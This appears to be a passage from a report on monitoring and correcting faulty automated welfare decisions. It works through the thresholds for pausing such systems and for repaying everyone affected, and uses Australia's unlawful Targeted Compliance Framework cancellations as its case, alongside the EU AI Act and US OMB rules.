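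The fourth task is to list everyone affected. Staff should search by the route each case took through the system, not by who complained, and should start with cases from well before the alarm. Suppose the agency noticed the fault only through its total number of appeals, after 61 days and about 1,070 wrong refusals. At an appeal rate of 11.5%, about 120 of the people wrongly refused would have appealed. If the agency corrected only their cases, about 950 others would still be without their money.

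The agency can correct the cases by replaying the original documents, which separates eligible from ineligible people without requiring a reply. The faulty component refused 1,220 people over the 61 days, about 146 of whom did not qualify anyway, so reversing every refusal would pay those 146 in error. If the agency instead wrote to everyone who had not appealed, inviting them to apply again, and 40% replied, as in Robodebt's 2015 pilot, about 570 eligible people would get nothing. The agency also has to undo later consequences of a wrong refusal, such as a debt or a penalty on the person's record.

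Finally, the agency tests the repair by running the 1,220 known cases through the repaired component. If it reads all of them correctly, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.25% on its error rate for such cases. Watching the denial rate is a weaker and much slower test. If the repair removed only nine-tenths of the fault, 1.76 wrong refusals a day would remain, and the cohort's excess would take about a month to reach three standard deviations. Staff should also rerun cases that the old component read correctly, in case the repair has broken something else.

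### When to pause

An agency usually has to decide whether to pause while it is still unsure that the fault exists. Pausing is worthwhile if

P × w × H > n × D

Here P is the chance that the alarm reflects a real fault, and w is the number of wrong refusals a day if the fault is real. H is the harm from each wrong refusal, n is the number of decisions the pause would hold each day, and D is the average harm from holding one.

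Suppose a wrong refusal does £600 of harm before the agency corrects it, including lost benefit, borrowing costs and distress. Holding a decision costs £20, including the reviewer's time and the applicant's wait. A real fault would then do £10,560 of harm a day (17.6 wrong refusals × £600).

| What the agency holds | Decisions held a day | Cost a day | Pause if the chance of a real fault exceeds |
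|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the cohort | 29.6 | £592 | 6% |
| All cases in the cohort | 100 | £2,000 | 19% |
| All refusals | 257.6 | £5,152 | 49% |
| All cases | 2,000 | £40,000 | Never worthwhile |

A narrow pause needs far less evidence than a broad one. If an agency can only switch everything off, it should never do so for this fault, even when it is certain the fault exists. The ability to hold only one cohort's refusals is therefore worth building in advance.

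The chance of a real fault depends on how often faults occur as well as on the alarm. Suppose a fault is present in this cohort on one day in 1,000. The control chart raises an alarm at 22 denials, which happens on 0.34% of fault-free days and almost every day with the fault. When the alarm goes off, the chance that the fault is real is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0034) = 23%

The agency should hold the cohort's refusals even though the alarm is probably false. Three reviewers could check them at ten files a day each. Even at only £150 of harm per wrong refusal, holding them would be justified if the alarm had more than a 22% chance of being correct.

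The agency should treat an alarm from a broad search with more caution. It might search 500 cohorts and expect a fault on one day in 1,000, in just one cohort. A count of 22 denials in a cohort would then have about a 0.06% chance of reflecting a fault, so the agency should not pause anything on that evidence. With 30 denials, the chance would be about 44%, which is enough to hold the whole cohort.

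H and D are hard to value. Someone who goes a month without income can lose their home, and later repayment will not restore it. Delay does more harm when the held decisions are approvals than when they are refusals, because everyone due an approval is waiting for money. D rises if held cases pile up faster than staff can review them. If an agency agrees on rough values in advance, it can at least debate them before anyone has a reason to want a particular answer.

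### The law changed but the software did not

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework shows how slowly a government may act on a warning. Since July 2018, the framework has penalised unemployed people who miss compulsory tasks, such as appointments and job applications. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia pays benefits and applies the financial penalties. After repeated failures, a person enters the penalty zone. The first failure in that zone costs one week's payment, the second costs two weeks' payment, and the third cancels the payment. The person must then reapply and goes four weeks without money.

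The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains how the cancellations became unlawful. Until 8 April 2022, the law required officials to cancel the payment of anyone who persistently failed to comply without a reasonable excuse. An amendment then changed "must cancel" to "may cancel", so officials also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response, for example to someone who had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

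Neither agency changed its software or its procedures. Staff took part in every case, but they still considered only whether the person had a reasonable excuse, not the question the law had added. As soon as they recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, the software cancelled the payment.

DEWR had meant the amendment to support its existing practice. Its policy team assumed its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy team understood the amendment. In April 2021, Services Australia asked what removing "must" would change and said a meeting about it was "critically important". DEWR replied that it did not intend to change any processes, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no evidence that Services Australia raised the matter again.

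Routine checks missed the fault because they were based on the same mistaken assumption. DEWR tested each software release against its business rules, but could not show that it tested them against the law. Services Australia's reviewers looked for decisions without a legal basis, but the agency assumed the automatic cancellations had one.

An alarm on the cancellation rate would probably have missed the fault too, because the practice stayed the same when the law changed. It would have been more useful to count the people who had no reasonable excuse but whose payments officials allowed to continue. That count should have risen above zero if officials were using their new discretion, but the software gave them no opportunity to do so.

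The cancellations also fell disproportionately on First Nations people, who made up 46% of those cut off but averaged only 16% of the people using the employment service, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). If the cancellations were spread evenly over time, there were about 50 in the first six weeks. About 23 of those 50 people would have been First Nations people, nearly six standard deviations above the eight expected from their share of the service's users. This disparity would have given officials a good reason to read the files. It would not have identified the missing discretion, because it could have come from earlier steps, such as private employment providers' decisions to record failures.

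### From a warning to a pause

Outside lawyers advising DEWR on a separate issue pointed out the fault in September 2023. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. By then, there had been 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. If the cancellations were evenly spread over time, roughly 350 came after the lawyers' warning, including more than 100 after the draft advice.

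The pause covered only one section of the law. Another 45 people then had their payments cancelled automatically under a different section, which applies to people who do not re-engage within four weeks of a suspension. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the software counted the four weeks from the wrong notice, which gave people two fewer days to re-engage. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* traces the fault to a change in December 2020. Staff found it in September 2024 while working on the system, and DEWR paused these cancellations on 24 September.

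The second fault may have affected far more people than the first. In discussing it, the Commonwealth Ombudsman cites a Guardian analysis that put the number of Australians with illegally cancelled payments at more than 300,000. If that figure is right, the 45 later cancellations would be a very small part of the problem.

DEWR had already learned that a repair can create a new fault. Two software errors had kept 1,165 people in the penalty zone for too long. DEWR identified the first in April 2020 and the second in June 2021, but did not release repairs until August and September 2023. The repairs caused a third error, which led to 99 incorrect penalties for 73 people before DEWR corrected it in April 2024. The consulting firm Deloitte, which completed a review in June 2025, found the system increasingly unstable and could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

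DEWR was also slow to tell people about the pause. It made no public announcement in July 2024 and first briefed the Ombudsman's staff on 27 November. In February 2025, Services Australia still warned a job seeker that another failure could lead to cancellation. DEWR later said it was maintaining the pause manually, which makes a daily count of cancellations especially important.

### Who should hold the power to stop

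DEWR's secretary, the department's most senior official, had the power to pause the cancellations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought it was unclear whether the secretary should have done so in September 2023, but concluded that the draft advice of March 2024 was enough to act on. By continuing the cancellations, DEWR left job seekers to bear the risk that it was wrong.

A rough calculation supports an even earlier pause. The average repayment was about $1,445, so an unlawful cancellation cost a person about that much. Pausing cost the government a similar amount for each person whose payment it could have lawfully cancelled. If a dollar matters three times as much to someone below the poverty line as it does to the government, pausing is better when at least 25% of cancellations are likely to be wrong. DEWR later recommended immediate compensation in about two-thirds of cases, so a 38% chance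 that the lawyers were right would have been enough to justify a pause. Officials did not have the two-thirds figure in 2023, but they could have estimated it by reviewing a sample of files.

The delay had causes beyond savings. All 985 cancellations saved the government only about $1.4 million over 27 months, whereas Robodebt's managers counted every wrong debt as a saving. Briefing notes on the framework's wider problems suggest other pressures. *Ten dead after welfare glitch ignored by government*, Morton's February 2025 article in The Saturday Paper, reports that DEWR advised the employment minister in September 2023 against removing the penalty zone. DEWR argued that removal would be disproportionate to the known faults, would probably reduce employment and could threaten the finances of private employment providers. It later told the newspaper that it had not modelled the effect on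 payments to those providers. A November 2024 brief listed the costs of a long pause and the risk that public statements would lead to class actions.

Lower employment is a real harm and belongs in the comparison. But the people weighing such harms may also suffer if the alarm proves correct, which is dangerous because they can nearly always find an innocent explanation for a rise in refusals, such as a different case mix or more fraud. Staff judged the framework's first two software errors not severe because COVID-19 arrangements were limiting their effects, according to documents that Morton quotes, and nobody revisited that judgment when conditions changed.

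An agency can reduce this danger by letting several people order a pause, including at least one with no responsibility for the programme's budget or targets. It can also make the pause automatic unless a named official gives a written, testable explanation within, say, two working days. If the official blames case mix, for example, analysts can check whether the standardised denial rate has stayed level. Restarting should require more evidence than pausing. In DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025), the secretary promised not to resume cancellations or reductions until the department could clearly show that the process was lawful. Before July 2024, they had effectively been allowed to continue unless someone could show that the process was unlawful.

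### Repaying people who never complained

DEWR started repaying people without waiting for complaints. *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* describes DEWR's review of all 985 cancellations. Reviewers first searched the records held by DEWR, Services Australia and the employment providers. If those records contained relevant information that was overlooked in the original decision, DEWR repaid the lost benefit. If the records were incomplete or appeared to support the cancellation, DEWR asked the person for more information, such as evidence of illness, family violence or unstable housing.

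By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended compensation in 651 cases, and 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80. Of the roughly 320 people without such a recommendation, only 54 (about one in six) had sent more information. Most people missed out once the remedy depended on their reply, as happens with a complaints process.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman judged this remedy unfair and unreasonable. Every cancellation had been unlawful, even if an official who considered the circumstances might have reached the same result. DEWR's first letter did not say when or why the cancellation had happened, yet people had to find evidence from up to three years earlier. Anyone with further losses, such as the cost of a loan, had to make a separate claim. DEWR argued that the government's compensation scheme required it to assess each person's actual harm. In its *Secretary's statement in response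 to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations that applied to it.

Repaying all 985 cancellations at the average of $1,445 would have cost only about $1.4 million. The head of a welfare-law organisation told Morton that the government had set aside $5 million for the remedy. Repaying everyone would have compensated some people whose payments an official could lawfully have cancelled, but it would also have reached those who did not answer the letter.

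Delay makes some of the harm impossible to repair. Morton reports that ten of the people who lost payments because of the framework's software errors had died by February 2025, and that officials could not contact another 41. Services Australia did not say how the ten died, and Morton does not establish that the lost payments caused any deaths.

A newer scheme covers people whose payments were cancelled under the four-week rule or for refusing or losing a job. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* explains that the department searches its own data for the people most likely to be eligible and has been inviting them to apply, in batches, since October 2026. Anyone else can apply too. A written statement is usually enough to claim the lost benefit, and claims for additional financial losses of up to $250 need little evidence.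 Applicants can claim all their losses at once, which addresses one of the Ombudsman's criticisms. DEWR's *Principles of compensation* adds that the department will invite people to apply when it is unsure whether they are eligible.

But this scheme depends even more on replies than the first one did, because DEWR will no longer pay anyone based on its own review alone. For the four-week rule, DEWR could use stored dates to identify who lost time. It can't know who would have re-engaged in the missing two days, but anyone who contacted their provider within two days of the cancellation has a very strong case. The department could repay those people without requiring an application.

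### Restarting the framework

DEWR is restarting the framework in stages. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (August 2026), Duggan, then the department's secretary, made the first stage conditional on successful testing of the software and better guidance for staff. On 26 October, DEWR resumed cancellations under the four-week rule and suspensions for refusing work. It had corrected the date calculation and rewritten the notices to explain what people must do and by when.

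The cancellations that required discretion remain paused, and DEWR expects to resume them in early 2027. They need a larger change because a person must be able to record a decision to continue the payment. The Point (2026) reports that the government has committed $44 million to repairing the framework, largely for human decision-makers. More staff will help only if the software waits for their decisions. DEWR could check this by publishing how often staff decide against a penalty, with separate figures for First Nations people and other groups that were cut off disproportionately.

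### Legal duties to monitor and respond

The 2022 Australian act that introduced the discretion also required DEWR's secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework for these job seekers, covering natural justice, human rights, transparency and freedom from bias, privacy, and accessibility, but it set no deadline. After the Robodebt royal commission, the secretary delayed the framework to keep it consistent with planned government-wide rules on automated decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that the secretary could have issued it and revised it later.

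More than four years after the act passed, the framework is still a draft. DEWR held a public consultation on it in September 2026 and is considering the responses. The subjects Parliament listed do not include outcomes by cohort, a threshold for pausing or a remedy for everyone affected, so job seekers will have those protections only if the final version adds them. The government-wide rules are also unfinished.

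The European Union's AI Act sets more detailed duties for high-risk AI systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits and those that assess creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. A provider, the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. A deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must monitor its operation and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

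Providers must also report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, usually within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limits are shorter for deaths and widespread breaches. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported that month.

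The AI Act does not require deployers to track denial rates by cohort, set a numerical threshold for suspension or find and repay everyone affected. Six months of logs would cover less than a quarter of the 27 months that Australia's unlawful cancellations lasted. The act generally excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt or the Targeted Compliance Framework.

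The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them for adverse effects and give affected people access to human review and appeal. They must stop using a system that does not meet these requirements unless a senior official grants a waiver. The memorandum does not prescribe cohorts or a numerical threshold, and for remedy it relies on individuals to challenge the decisions made about them. It replaced a 2024 memorandum that had explicitly required agencies to monitor such systems for discrimination.

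The Commonwealth Ombudsman came closer to requiring a remedy for everyone affected. He recommended that DEWR and Services Australia prepare a plan for measuring the scale of errors and correcting them promptly, possibly for whole groups at once and not only case by case. Both agencies accepted his recommendations, but these are not legally binding.
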